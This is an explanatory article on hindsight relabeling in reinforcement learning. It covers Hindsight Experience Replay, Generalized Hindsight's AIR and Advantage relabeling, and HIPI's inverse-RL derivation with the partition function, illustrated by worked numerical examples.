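# Relabeling trajectories with general reward functions through inverse reinforcement learning

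## What is hindsight relabeling, and why do goals make it easy?

Hindsight relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. It takes a recording of the agent attempting one task and stores it as training data for another task that the behavior suits better. Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to the left edge of a table and pushes it to the right edge instead. The recording is nearly worthless as an attempt at the left edge, but it is a pretty good example of how to get a box to the right edge, so a robot that must learn both tasks can use it.

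When a task is to bring about some state of the world, the better task is easy to find because its goal is whatever state the agent reached. Many other tasks can't be defined by a single state. For example, a walking robot may have to go fast while saving battery, and no single moment of its walk shows the trade-off between the two. Two methods from 2020, Generalized Hindsight and Hindsight Inference for Policy Improvement (HIPI), extend relabeling to such tasks by inferring a reward function from the behavior.

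### Tasks, trajectories and two ways to learn from them

At each time step, the agent observes the state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are called the dynamics, and they describe, for instance, the physics of the arm, the box and the table. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, written τ.

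A task, here, is one reward function out of a known family. The parameter ψ picks it out, and r_ψ(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s under that task. If the family consists of spots on a table to which the arm might push a box, ψ is a pair of coordinates. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

R_ψ(τ) = r_ψ(s₀, a₀) + γ r_ψ(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_ψ(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A task-conditioned policy π(a | s, ψ) takes the task as an extra input, so that one neural network can act on every task in the family. The ψ that it receives during an episode is the commanded task.

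Training usually draws on a replay buffer, a large store of single steps (s, a, r, s′) from past episodes. An algorithm such as Q-learning samples steps from the buffer and maintains an estimate Q(s, a, ψ) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. It moves the estimate toward

r_ψ(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′, ψ), with the maximum over next actions a′,

which is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next action. The formula has no place for the policy that chose a. An outdated policy may have chosen it, or a policy pursuing some other task. Learning that can use data of this kind is off-policy learning.

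Behavior cloning is a cruder method that uses supervised learning to train the policy to reproduce the recorded action for each state and task, without using rewards. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang et al., 2025) combines it with off-policy learning on relabeled data, treating whatever action the agent took as a good action for a goal it later reached. A wrong task label does more direct damage in behavior cloning because the policy copies the actions regardless, whereas an off-policy learner would at least receive low rewards with a trajectory that fits the task badly.

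### Why a trajectory can move to another task

The probability that a task-conditioned policy produces a given trajectory is a product of factors:

q(τ | ψ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, ψ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The task ψ appears only in the policy's factors. If the arm hits a box with a certain force, the box slides the same distance whichever spot the arm was aiming at. Each recorded step is therefore a valid sample of how the environment responds under any task in the family. Relabeling keeps s, a and s′, replaces ψ with another task ψ′, and recomputes the reward as r_ψ′(s, a). *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced HIPI, describes recomputing rewards this way as a common trick for increasing the amount of data available to each task.

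Hindsight relabeling requires a known reward function. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oracle access" for the ability to compute the reward of any recorded step under any task without going back to the environment. A formula for the distance between box and target meets this requirement. A person who watched each attempt and graded it against the commanded task does not, because those grades can't be used to work out rewards for other tasks. The dynamics must also stay the same, since a trajectory recorded with a light box doesn't show what would happen with a heavy one.

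Even where both conditions hold, a relabeled trajectory can be valid but useless. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The walk succeeds at "walk to the dentist" and fails at "walk to the office". It also fails at "walk to the gym", but is still helpful for that task if it passes a road that leads to the gym. A learner needs some successes among its examples, but early in training the replay buffer contains almost exclusively failures at the commanded goal, as *SUN* (2026), a paper on novelty in reinforcement learning, points out. A relabeling method therefore needs a rule for choosing the new task.

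### Hindsight Experience Replay

The standard relabeling rule for goals comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which compares it to learning hockey. When a player shoots at the net and misses to the right, an ordinary algorithm learns only that those movements do not score. But one could also conclude that they would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

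In a short example episode, the arm has to push a box to spot A, but the box ends up at spot B. The reward for each step is 0 if the box is at the goal afterward and −1 otherwise.

| Step | What happens | Reward for goal A | Reward for goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper moves up to the box | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | The gripper pushes and the box starts to move | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | The gripper keeps pushing | −1 | −1 |
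| 4 | The box arrives at B | −1 | 0 |

All four steps get the same reward under goal A, so the rewards don't distinguish good pushes from bad ones. Under goal B, the last step gets a higher reward than the others, and repeated Q-learning updates carry that difference back to the earlier pushes. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) stores the episode twice, once as a failure at A and once as a success at B. A policy that takes the goal as an input can then generalize from spots where boxes have landed to spots where none has landed yet.

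The rule assumes that the reward is binary, so a state either achieves a goal or doesn't. It also assumes that there is a map from each state to a goal that the state achieves. For the box, the map returns the box's position. If the goal is only to reach a certain x coordinate, the map takes (x, y) and returns x.

The binary reward does more work than it seems to. Since 0 is the most that any step can pay, a state that passes the test for B has earned everything there was to earn at that moment, and nobody needs to ask how other trajectories fared at B. (The arm may have taken a roundabout way there. Off-policy learning can shorten the route later, while behavior cloning would copy the detour.)

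The map from states to goals is easy to obtain in robotics benchmarks and harder to obtain elsewhere. Matthews and colleagues use Craftax, a game that generates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same observation twice and a particular state makes no sense as a goal. Their goals are instead conditions, such as standing next to a tree, and one state may satisfy several at once. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) likewise extends relabeling from single states to conditions that a set of states can meet. These are still yes-or-no goals that one can check against a recorded state.

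HER works very well on tasks with goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested it on a task where each action flips one bit in a string of n bits, and the reward stays at −1 until the string matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an untrained agent will almost never reach the target by chance. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, solved the task for up to 13 bits alone and up to 50 with HER. The researchers then tested HER on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of these tasks alone but nearly mastered all of them with HER, although half of the training episodes in the lifting task began with the box already in the gripper. HER helped even when every episode had the same goal.

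Substitute goals worked best when they were drawn from states later in the same episode, with four or eight substitutes per step. Only this variant came close to solving the sliding task. Goals drawn at random from all of training did worse than goals from the same episode. Both kinds of label are equally valid in the sense of the previous section, so the difference must come from how well the label fits the trajectory.

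Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with graded ones based on the distance between object and goal. With every version they tried, DDPG failed on all of the arm tasks, with or without HER, so relabeling doesn't explain the failure. They suspect that the graded reward was a poor stand-in for success and that its penalties discouraged exploration, since some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

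### What the final state leaves open

With more general rewards the difficulty lies in the label itself. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, built a small environment called PointReacher that makes this easy to see. A point starts at the center of a square and moves at most 0.1 along each axis per step, for 20 steps. Six numbers specify the task. Two are the coordinates of a goal, two are the coordinates of an obstacle, and the remaining two fix the weights on goal, energy and obstacle. The weights are never negative, and their squares sum to one. The reward at each step is

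r_ψ(s, a) = w_goal · 2 exp(−d_goal² / 0.08²) − w_energy · ‖a‖ + w_obst · log₁₀(0.01 + d_obst²)

where d_goal and d_obst are the point's distances from the goal and the obstacle, and ‖a‖ is the length of its move. Before weighting, the goal term is worth 2 at the goal itself and less than 0.04 at a distance of 0.16, so that merely getting near pays little. The obstacle term is −2 on top of the obstacle and −1 at a distance of 0.3.

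The obstacle is imaginary, so the point can pass through it and only loses reward. This keeps the dynamics identical across tasks, as relabeling requires. Li and colleagues see this as a useful way for an agent to practice avoiding something dangerous without it being present.

Now suppose the point travels from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0) and stays there. HER's rule puts the goal at (0.3, 0), which seems right. But the point could have gone straight there, through (0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0), in the same number of steps. Whether the detour was a good idea depends on the other four numbers. Here is what the reward formula gives, without discounting, for three tasks with that goal.

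| Obstacle at | Weights on goal, energy, obstacle | Route with the higher return | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0), on the direct route | 0.31, 0.31, 0.90 | Detour | 0.33 |
| (0.15, 0.2), beyond the detour | 0.31, 0.31, 0.90 | Direct | 0.79 |
| (0.15, 0), on the direct route | 0.90, 0.31, 0.31 | Direct | 0.17 |

The final state and the goal are the same in every row, but the detour beats the direct route only in the top row. If the detour is stored under either of the other tasks, it shows a worse way to reach the goal, and a behavior-cloned policy would learn to take it for no reason.

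The bend of the path, not its endpoint, contains some evidence about the obstacle. When Li and colleagues relabeled a curved PointReacher path with their own method, the inferred obstacle landed inside the curve, where a straight path would have hit it. HER can replace the goal coordinates in such a task but leaves the obstacle where it was. Another of their environments is a simulated two-legged runner whose task is a set of weights on speed, rotation, height and energy use. HER cannot relabel trajectories for this task at all, because no state of the runner is a set of weights.

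Graded rewards also provide no yes-or-no test of success. A return of −3 on a PointReacher task may be excellent or dreadful, depending on the returns other trajectories could achieve on that task. A successful trajectory therefore has to be something like one whose return is close to the best achievable.

Choosing the label then becomes a problem of inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), which reverses the usual task of finding good behavior for a given reward function. Inverse RL takes behavior, normally an expert's, and looks for a reward function under which that behavior is good. Relabeling has only the agent's own trajectories, many of them poor, but it can treat each one as a demonstration of some task. Eysenbach and colleagues and Li and colleagues made this connection independently in the same year. Their methods use different rules to choose the label, but both look for a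 task for which the recorded trajectory was close to optimal. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that HER's final-state rule is a special case of inverse RL.

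## How does Generalized Hindsight choose a task for a trajectory?

Generalized Hindsight scores a trajectory on a task by comparing its return on that task with the return the agent usually achieves. Li and colleagues propose two methods that differ only in how they make this comparison. Approximate inverse RL relabeling (AIR) compares the trajectory with others the agent has stored. Advantage relabeling compares it with a neural network's estimate of how well the agent would do on the task.

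### One episode, two copies

Training repeats these steps for every episode:

1. Draw a task ψ at random from the family and let the agent attempt it, which produces a trajectory τ.
2. Draw K candidate tasks at random from the same family.
3. Score τ on each candidate.
4. Keep the m candidates with the highest scores.
5. Store τ in the replay buffer under the commanded task.
6. Store τ again under each task kept in step 4, with all of its rewards recomputed.
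7. Improve the policy with some rounds of off-policy learning on the buffer.

Li and colleagues drew K = 100 candidates in every environment and kept only the best one (m = 1). For step 7 they used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. Any other off-policy algorithm would also work.

A hundred random candidates cover some task families much better than others. In AntDirection, one of the test environments, a simulated four-legged robot has to run in a given direction, and its reward is its speed as long as its heading is within 15 degrees of the target. About eight of 100 random directions will fall within 15 degrees of any heading, so the candidates will include a fitting task for a trajectory in which the robot runs steadily one way. PointReacher tasks have six numbers, and a grid with only two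 values for each would contain 64 tasks. The label for a PointReacher trajectory is therefore the best of a coarse sample, and the inferred obstacle is likely to be in roughly the right place at best.

Generalized Hindsight scores the whole trajectory rather than single steps. A step toward a distant goal may give no immediate reward, so choosing a task by the reward of one step would favor tasks that reward the agent right away.

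Li and colleagues keep a copy of each trajectory under the commanded task, even though the inferred task suits it better, because off-policy learning becomes unreliable if the buffer contains too little of what the current policy does on a task. Suppose the estimate Q(s, a, ψ) is much too high for an action that the policy favors on ψ. If no recorded step shows the action's actual reward, nothing corrects the estimate. The original copies help because they record the policy's own behavior on the tasks it was pursuing. With m = 1, half of the stored steps carry the commanded task. HER relabels about 80 percent of its steps, and Li and colleagues suspect that it leaves the rest unchanged because of the same need for balance.

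The original copies also contain most of the failures. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues objected that the relabeling strategy considers only successful trajectories, although off-policy learning also depends on informative failures. The objection is fair for the relabeled copies, but the originals supply some of the missing failures, at least while the agent is still bad at its assigned tasks.

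### Why the highest return misleads

The obvious score for step 3 is the return itself. One would compute R_ψ(τ) for every candidate and keep the task with the largest number. This works with yes-or-no goals, but with general rewards it can fail completely, and Li and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose the family contains a task ψ₁ that always pays one more than every other task:

r_ψ₁(s, a) = 1 + max r_ψ(s, a), with the maximum over all other tasks ψ.

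Whatever the agent does, its return on ψ₁ exceeds its return on any other task by at least 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each step of the episode. With the 20 steps and discount factor of 0.97 that Li and colleagues use for PointReacher, the gap is at least 15. Whenever ψ₁ is among the candidates, every trajectory would be assigned to it, including those that are terrible by that task's standards.

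The same thing happens in a milder form without a contrived task. In PointReacher, only the goal term can add much to the return. The detour in the previous section goes around an obstacle at (0.15, 0). On the task that explains the detour, which has a weight of 0.90 on the obstacle, the trajectory's undiscounted return is about −17. On a task with the same goal and no weight on energy or the obstacle, it is about 34. The highest-return rule would therefore choose the second task, even though the straight route has a higher return on that task than the detour does.

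Eysenbach and colleagues independently make the same objection, that choosing the highest reward would often assign most trajectories to the easiest task. In their example, there are two trajectories and two tasks, one of which has larger rewards. The rule assigns both trajectories to that task, although one trajectory suits the other task better. HIPI corrects for this with the partition function, which measures how easy it is to get high returns on a task.

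Generalized Hindsight also needs a standard for judging a trajectory's return on each task. The best achievable return would be ideal, but it is unknown until the agent has solved the task. AIR and Advantage relabeling each replace it with a different estimate.

### AIR: comparison with stored trajectories

AIR keeps the N most recent trajectories, τ₁ to τ_N. For a new trajectory τ and a candidate task ψ, it computes the returns of all of them on ψ and then the share that τ equals or beats:

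P(τ, ψ) = (1/N) × (number of stored trajectories τⱼ with R_ψ(τ) ≥ R_ψ(τⱼ))

The candidate with the largest share becomes the inferred task. The stored trajectories may come from attempts at any task, because the reward function can be used to compute their returns on every task.

Here is a small example with two candidates and four stored trajectories.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the new trajectory | 90 | 12 |
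| Returns of the stored trajectories | 95, 92, 88, 97 | 3, 5, 8, 10 |
| Share that the new one equals or beats | 1/4 | 4/4 |

The highest-return rule picks A because the trajectory's return is 90 on A and only 12 on B. AIR picks B because a return of 12 on B beats all four stored trajectories, whereas three of the four did better than 90 on A. Adding a large bonus to every return on A, or multiplying them all by a hundred, would not change AIR's choice, because the stored trajectories' returns would change in the same way.

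The connection to inverse RL is quite direct. Many inverse RL methods start from an expert's trajectory τ_E and look for a task ψ such that

R_ψ(τ_E) ≥ R_ψ(τ′) for every other trajectory τ′.

Max-margin inverse RL looks for a task on which the expert's trajectory outscores every other trajectory by the largest possible margin. AIR approximates this by comparing the agent's trajectory with only the N trajectories in storage. Because the agent's trajectory may not be the best one for any task, AIR looks for the task on which it outscores the largest share of those N. The size of the margin doesn't affect this share.

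Li and colleagues write that AIR would find the correct task perfectly as N approaches infinity, because it would compare the trajectory with infinitely many random ones. This holds only if the correct task is among the K candidates and the stored trajectories include the better ways of doing each task. AIR stores the agent's recent trajectories, so an agent that stays in one part of its environment could store a million of them without finding out how much reward a task gives elsewhere.

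With small N the trouble is ties. Four stored trajectories allow only five different scores, so 100 candidates are bound to share them, and several may share the top one. AIR breaks a tie by taking the task with the higher advantage, which is the return minus a value estimate:

A(τ, ψ) = R_ψ(τ) − V(s₀, ψ)

Here V(s₀, ψ) estimates the return the current policy would get from the starting state s₀ when conditioned on ψ.

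Because the definition counts ties ("equals or beats"), a trajectory can also get a perfect score for a task on which every trajectory gets zero reward. In PointTrajectory, another of the environments, a point has to follow a wavy curve away from the center of a square, and it gets exactly zero reward as long as it moves the opposite way. Suppose that the four stored trajectories and the new one all went east. On an eastward curve, the new one might beat three of the four. On a westward curve, all five get zero, so the new trajectory ties with the others and gets a perfect score for a task that it did nothing to accomplish. Inverse RL has a general version of this problem, since a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. The value estimate can't help if no other candidate task has a perfect score. A larger and more varied store makes such cases rarer.

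But a larger store makes AIR slower. AIR computes the reward of every step of every stored trajectory on every candidate, so its running time grows in proportion to K × N × T, where T is the number of steps in an episode. Because the candidates are new each time, it can't reuse the returns from the previous episode. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues used N = 500 for AntDirection and for the two-legged runner, where episodes last 1,000 steps. With 100 candidates, that makes 50 million reward computations for each new trajectory, and they report that AIR took much longer to run in these environments than the other methods.

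### Advantage relabeling: comparison with a value estimate

Advantage relabeling doesn't use the stored trajectories. It applies only the tie-breaker, picking the candidate task with the largest R_ψ(τ) − V(s₀, ψ). If the value estimates in the example are 93 for A and 7 for B, the advantages are 90 − 93 = −3 and 12 − 7 = +5, so this method also picks B.

The time this takes grows only with K × T. For the 1,000-step episodes above, that means 100,000 reward computations per trajectory in place of 50 million. No extra network is necessary either, because SAC already trains two networks, Q₁ and Q₂, to estimate returns. Li and colleagues feed them the starting state and the action a that the policy would take there on task ψ, and use the lower of the two estimates:

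V(s₀, ψ) = min(Q₁(s₀, a, ψ), Q₂(s₀, a, ψ))

Using the lower one guards against overestimates. In the final version of the paper, Li and colleagues put the saving in total training time at 5 to 15 percent. This is much less than one might expect from the difference in reward computations, because most of the training time is spent on other things.

Comparing advantages requires good value estimates for all the candidate tasks. An equal error on every task does no harm, because it shifts all the advantages equally, but an error on one task can change the label. If the networks overestimated the value of B as 16, its advantage would fall to −4 and the trajectory would go to A. AIR would still pick B, because B wins outright on the share and the value estimate isn't used. With a small store and many ties, however, AIR depends on the same networks.

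Errors in the other direction may be more common early in training. If the agent has rarely done well on a task, the networks may underestimate what the policy could achieve on it, and mediocre trajectories will look good by comparison. This should partly correct itself, since every trajectory stored under the task gives the networks more data about it.

Advantage relabeling also depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas AIR does not. Subtracting the value removes a constant bonus, so the task whose reward is always one higher than the others' is no longer chosen for every trajectory. But suppose the new trajectory has an advantage of +1 on a third task, C. Multiplying all of C's rewards by ten leaves the best behavior on C unchanged but raises the advantage to +10, so C now beats B. The squares of the two-legged runner's weights sum to one, as PointReacher's do, so no task in either family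 is a multiple of another. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because the reward for a step at the goal is still far larger than the energy penalty for a step.

Li and colleagues describe Advantage relabeling as more efficient but less accurate than AIR. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about failures called this speculation and pointed out that the paper doesn't bound how closely either rule approximates inverse RL. The criticism is fair, because AIR has sampling error from its small store, Advantage relabeling has estimation error from its networks, and there is no general reason why one should be larger. In Li and colleagues' test of whether the labels recover the true task, Advantage relabeling was slightly more precise except on tasks with a large energy weight.

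### Near-optimal compared with what?

Li and colleagues say that a well-chosen label turns a trajectory into a "pseudo-demonstration", which they define as one that does better on the new task than any of the agent's previous trajectories. "Near-optimal" in Generalized Hindsight therefore means better than the agent's own recent record, which is a much weaker condition than being close to the best achievable return. Suppose the best possible returns in the example are 98 on A and 80 on B. The new trajectory then comes close to the best possible return on A and gets less than a sixth of the best possible return on B. Both rules still assign it to B, because it is the best attempt at B so far.

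Most stored trajectories were attempts at other tasks, so AIR often compares the new trajectory with what the agent happened to achieve on the candidate task while attempting something else. Suppose the store holds ten AntDirection trajectories, and the robot ran in the commanded direction each time. There is about a 42 percent chance that none of those directions was within 15 degrees of north. In that case, a slow walk north would probably count as the best northward run in the store. With 500 trajectories, about 42 would have had commanded directions within that range, and the slow walk would no longer stand out. The value estimate is a more relevant standard in this respect because it concerns what the policy would do if told to run north.

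Comparisons are weakest at the start of training. The second trajectory is compared with only one other, so the share of trajectories it beats on each candidate task is either 0 or 1. Many of the 100 candidates will tie at 1, and value networks with almost no training then determine the choice among them. The procedure also has no minimum score, so even a trajectory that is bad at every task gets a label. Another NeurIPS reviewer worried that a badly chosen m could make this worse. With m = 5, for example, a trajectory that suits one task would also be assigned to four tasks that it suits less well.

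The standard for assigning a trajectory to a task rises as the agent improves. Once recent trajectories earn 60 or 70 on task B, a return of 12 beats none of them and falls far below the value estimate, so Generalized Hindsight would assign a new trajectory like the one in the example to a different task. The old trajectory stays in the buffer as an example of B long after the agent has learned to do better, because the method chooses a task only once, when a trajectory arrives.

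An off-policy learner can tolerate this fairly well because it can still learn better behavior from later trajectories with higher returns on B. The main drawback is that the same trajectory might have been more useful under another task.

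## Why can relabeling be treated as inverse reinforcement learning?

Li and colleagues began with a practical way to compare trajectories and then argued that it approximates inverse RL. Eysenbach and colleagues instead began with a single objective for learning many tasks at once. They showed that an agent can improve on this objective by changing its trajectories, which is RL, or by changing the task labels on the trajectories it already has, which is inverse RL. Solving for the best labels gives an exact formula, which their method, HIPI, approximates.

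### A target for trajectories and tasks

The derivation starts from maximum-entropy RL, the kind of RL that SAC performs. An agent of this kind should earn high returns while keeping its behavior as random as it can afford to. One can express this by writing down how often an ideal agent would produce each trajectory on task ψ:

p(τ | ψ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(R_ψ(τ)) / Z(ψ)

The factors for the starting state and the dynamics are the same for every task. The exponential makes trajectories with higher reward more likely. If two trajectories have the same environment factors and one earns 3 more units of reward, the ideal agent produces that one about 20 times as often. The derivation leaves out discounting, so R_ψ(τ) is a plain sum of rewards. The partition function Z(ψ) sums the rest of the formula over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum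 to one.

Researchers in inverse RL use the same formula to describe a demonstrator who usually behaves well but not always. They call it the maximum-entropy model.

To cover many tasks at once, one multiplies by the prior p(ψ), which is how often the agent has to perform each task:

p(τ, ψ) = p(ψ) × p(τ | ψ)

This is the target. The agent's actual records have a distribution of their own, q(τ, ψ), which is the probability that a randomly drawn episode contains trajectory τ and has the label ψ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the records are from the target:

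D(q ‖ p) = the average, over episodes drawn from q, of log q(τ, ψ) − log p(τ, ψ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Eysenbach and colleagues define multi-task RL as minimizing this divergence.

### Changing the trajectories or changing the labels

Suppose first that the tasks keep their prior probabilities and only the policy can change. Then q(τ, ψ) = p(ψ) q(τ | ψ). The starting state and the dynamics appear in both q and p, so they cancel, and what remains is

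−D(q ‖ p) = average of [R_ψ(τ) − Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, ψ) − log Z(ψ)]

The first term is the return. The second is larger when the policy is more random, so it is SAC's bonus for randomness. Z(ψ) doesn't depend on the policy, so RL algorithms can ignore it. Minimizing the KL divergence in this way is therefore maximum-entropy RL.

Now suppose that the trajectories are fixed, because they are already in the replay buffer, and only the labels can change. Then q(τ, ψ) = q(τ) q(ψ | τ), where q(ψ | τ) is the relabeling distribution, the probability of storing τ under each task. For a given trajectory, the part of −D(q ‖ p) that depends on the labels is

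average over ψ of [log p(ψ) + R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) − log q(ψ | τ)]

The dynamics drop out again because they are the same for every task. But log Z(ψ) differs between tasks, so it now has to stay. The last term favors spreading a trajectory over several tasks instead of putting all the probability on one. The distribution that makes the whole expression largest is

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

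where ∝ means that one divides by the sum over all tasks to make the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum because, apart from a constant, the expression equals minus the KL divergence between q(ψ | τ) and this distribution, and that can't be better than zero.

The same formula follows from Bayes' rule. If a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model produces τ, the probability that the demonstrator was pursuing ψ is proportional to p(ψ) p(τ | ψ). Leaving out the factors that all tasks share gives p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)). The best relabeling distribution is therefore the posterior that maximum-entropy inverse RL computes. Although the commanded task is known, the formula doesn't use it, so HIPI treats each trajectory as if it came from a fairly competent demonstrator whose task is unknown.

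log Z(ψ) is also the baseline that Generalized Hindsight had to estimate. Eysenbach and colleagues point out in the preprint of their paper that log Z(ψ) equals the highest average return, including the randomness bonus, that any policy can achieve on ψ. This is exact only if the dynamics are deterministic, since Z(ψ) otherwise also includes credit for lucky outcomes. So R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) compares a trajectory with the best achievable behavior on the task. Advantage relabeling instead subtracts V(s₀, ψ), an estimate of what the current policy would achieve. The two scores would be nearly the same for an agent that had mastered every task and had accurate value estimates.

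The drawback is that computing log Z(ψ) exactly is as hard as solving the task.

### Final-state relabeling as a special case

Eysenbach and colleagues recover HER's final-state rule with a reward of −∞ if the agent is not at the goal on the last step, and 0 otherwise. A trajectory that ends in state s_T then has a return of 0 for the goal s_T and −∞ for every other goal. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0, the posterior assigns the trajectory to s_T with probability one. The partition function doesn't change this because every other goal has zero probability.

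They add that people rarely care about a policy's expected reward under this reward function. A policy that reaches its goal 99 times out of 100 has an expected return of −∞, the same as a policy that never reaches it.

HER normally trains with a milder reward, which makes inverse RL's choice of task less certain. In the box-pushing example, the four-step episode earned −4 for the commanded spot A and −3 for spot B, where the box ended up. If A and B are the only candidates and are equally common and equally hard, the posterior assigns the episode to B with probability 0.73, whereas HER's rule always chooses B. So the two rules agree exactly under the infinite penalty but only roughly under the reward that the agent learns from.

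### What the partition function does

The partition function matters when tasks differ in how much reward they give. In an example with two trajectories and two equally common tasks, ψ₁ gives more reward than ψ₂ whatever the agent does.

| | Task ψ₁ | Task ψ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Return of τ₁ | 10 | 2 |
| Return of τ₂ | 9 | 4 |
| log Z, estimated from these two trajectories | 10.31 | 4.13 |
| Return of τ₁ minus log Z | −0.31 | −2.13 |
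| Return of τ₂ minus log Z | −1.31 | −0.13 |

Without log Z, the probability of a task would be proportional to exp(R_ψ(τ)), and both trajectories would go to ψ₁ with a probability above 0.99. This would be bad for ψ₂, which would get almost no data, and slightly bad for ψ₁, which would get the weaker trajectory as well as the stronger one.

The estimate of log Z(ψ₁) in the table is log(e¹⁰ + e⁹) = 10.31, and the estimate of log Z(ψ₂) is log(e² + e⁴) = 4.13. After we subtract these from the rewards, τ₁ goes to ψ₁ with probability 0.86 and τ₂ goes to ψ₂ with probability 0.77.

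On each task, exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)) is the trajectory's share of the total exponentiated return. τ₁ has 73 percent of the total on ψ₁ and 12 percent on ψ₂, so normalizing the two shares gives 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86 for ψ₁. Unlike the share that AIR computes, this share also depends on how far the trajectory's return exceeds the others.

If every trajectory's reward for task ψ₁ increased by 100, log Z(ψ₁) would also increase by 100 and the labels would stay the same. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this case by adding a constant to one task's reward. They go further in their discussion of broader impact, writing that an adversary can't bias HIPI toward a task by scaling that task's reward.

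Adding a constant to all of a task's returns doesn't change which trajectories are assigned to it, but multiplying its rewards can. Suppose a batch has 32 trajectories and there are two candidate tasks. On the first task, one trajectory's return is at least 10 higher than any other's. On the second, the rewards are so small that all 32 returns are nearly equal, and each trajectory's share is about 1/32, or 0.03. The best trajectory on the first task is assigned to that task with probability 0.97. The others each have a share of at most 0.00005 on the first task, so practically all of them go to the second. Shrinking a task's rewards could therefore attract most of the data to it.

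This follows from the maximum-entropy model, in which an agent with almost nothing to gain or lose acts nearly at random. Mediocre behavior is therefore good evidence for a task with tiny rewards. But this means that the units of the reward matter in HIPI and Advantage relabeling, though not in AIR.

### HIPI-RL: relabeling single steps

One can't compute the return of a whole trajectory from the single steps in a replay buffer. HIPI-RL, the version of HIPI for off-policy learning, replaces the return with the soft Q-function Q̃(s, a, ψ). This is an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and then following the policy for ψ, with the randomness bonus included. SAC learns this function anyway. The relabeling distribution becomes

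q(ψ | s, a) ∝ p(ψ) exp(Q̃(s, a, ψ) − log Z(ψ))

HIPI-RL then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw n steps from the replay buffer, along with their n commanded tasks.
2. Compute Q̃(s, a, ψ) for each of the n steps on each of the n tasks.
3. For each task, estimate log Z(ψ) from its n values.
4. For each step, draw a new task with probability proportional to exp(Q̃(s, a, ψ) − log Z(ψ)).
5. Recompute the rewards for the new tasks and update the networks with SAC.

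Between updates, the agent draws a task from the prior, attempts it and adds the new steps to the buffer.

Step 4 omits the prior because the candidates already reflect it. Tasks that the agent has to perform often will usually appear more often among the commanded tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues used batches of 32, so each batch requires 32 × 32 = 1,024 values of Q̃. The amount of computation depends on the batch size, not on the number of tasks in the family, which may be infinite. With so few candidates, however, the best task for a step may not be in the batch.

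Unlike Generalized Hindsight, HIPI-RL draws a new label each time it takes a step from the buffer, so a step that once seemed good for one task can be relabeled for another as the agent improves. It also draws the label at random instead of always taking the most probable task, so a step that is useful for several tasks, such as the first few meters of a walk, will serve as training data for all of them over time.

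The soft Q-function also lets inverse RL label a step with goals that the recorded trajectory never reached, because the function depends on what the agent could do after the step rather than on what it did next. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with two recorded paths that cross in a gridworld, one from A to B and one from C to D. HER labels the steps that start at A only with the goal B. But the agent could walk from A to the crossing and turn off toward D, so both B and D are likely goals under inverse RL. The trajectory version of the formula couldn't assign D to these steps, because the recorded path from A never arrives there.

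HIPI-RL depends partly on its own output, because it uses Q̃ to choose labels and SAC trains Q̃ on the relabeled data. If an untrained network gives similar values for every task, HIPI-RL will relabel nearly uniformly at random. Eysenbach and colleagues report that when their inverse RL step failed, it failed in this way. They consider this fairly harmless because random relabeling did surprisingly well in their experiments.

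### The estimate of the partition function

Step 3 uses this estimate:

log Z(ψ) ≈ log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(Q̃(sᵢ, aᵢ, ψ))] + log n

The two factors of n cancel, so this is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, as in the table above. (The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the logarithm, but the formula in the text has it.)

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. One source of error is that the batch contains only trajectories the agent has already produced, while the true partition function covers all those it could produce. If the agent has never done well on a task, the estimate of log Z(ψ) will be too low and mediocre behavior will look close to optimal.

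Suppose we add a third trajectory to the example in the table, with a return of 0 on ψ₁ and 20 on ψ₂. The estimate of log Z(ψ₂) rises from 4.13 to about 20, so the score of τ₂ on ψ₂ falls from −0.13 to about −16, and τ₂ is almost certain to be relabeled with ψ₁. The returns of τ₂ are the same as before, but the new trajectory is evidence that a return of 4 on ψ₂ is poor.

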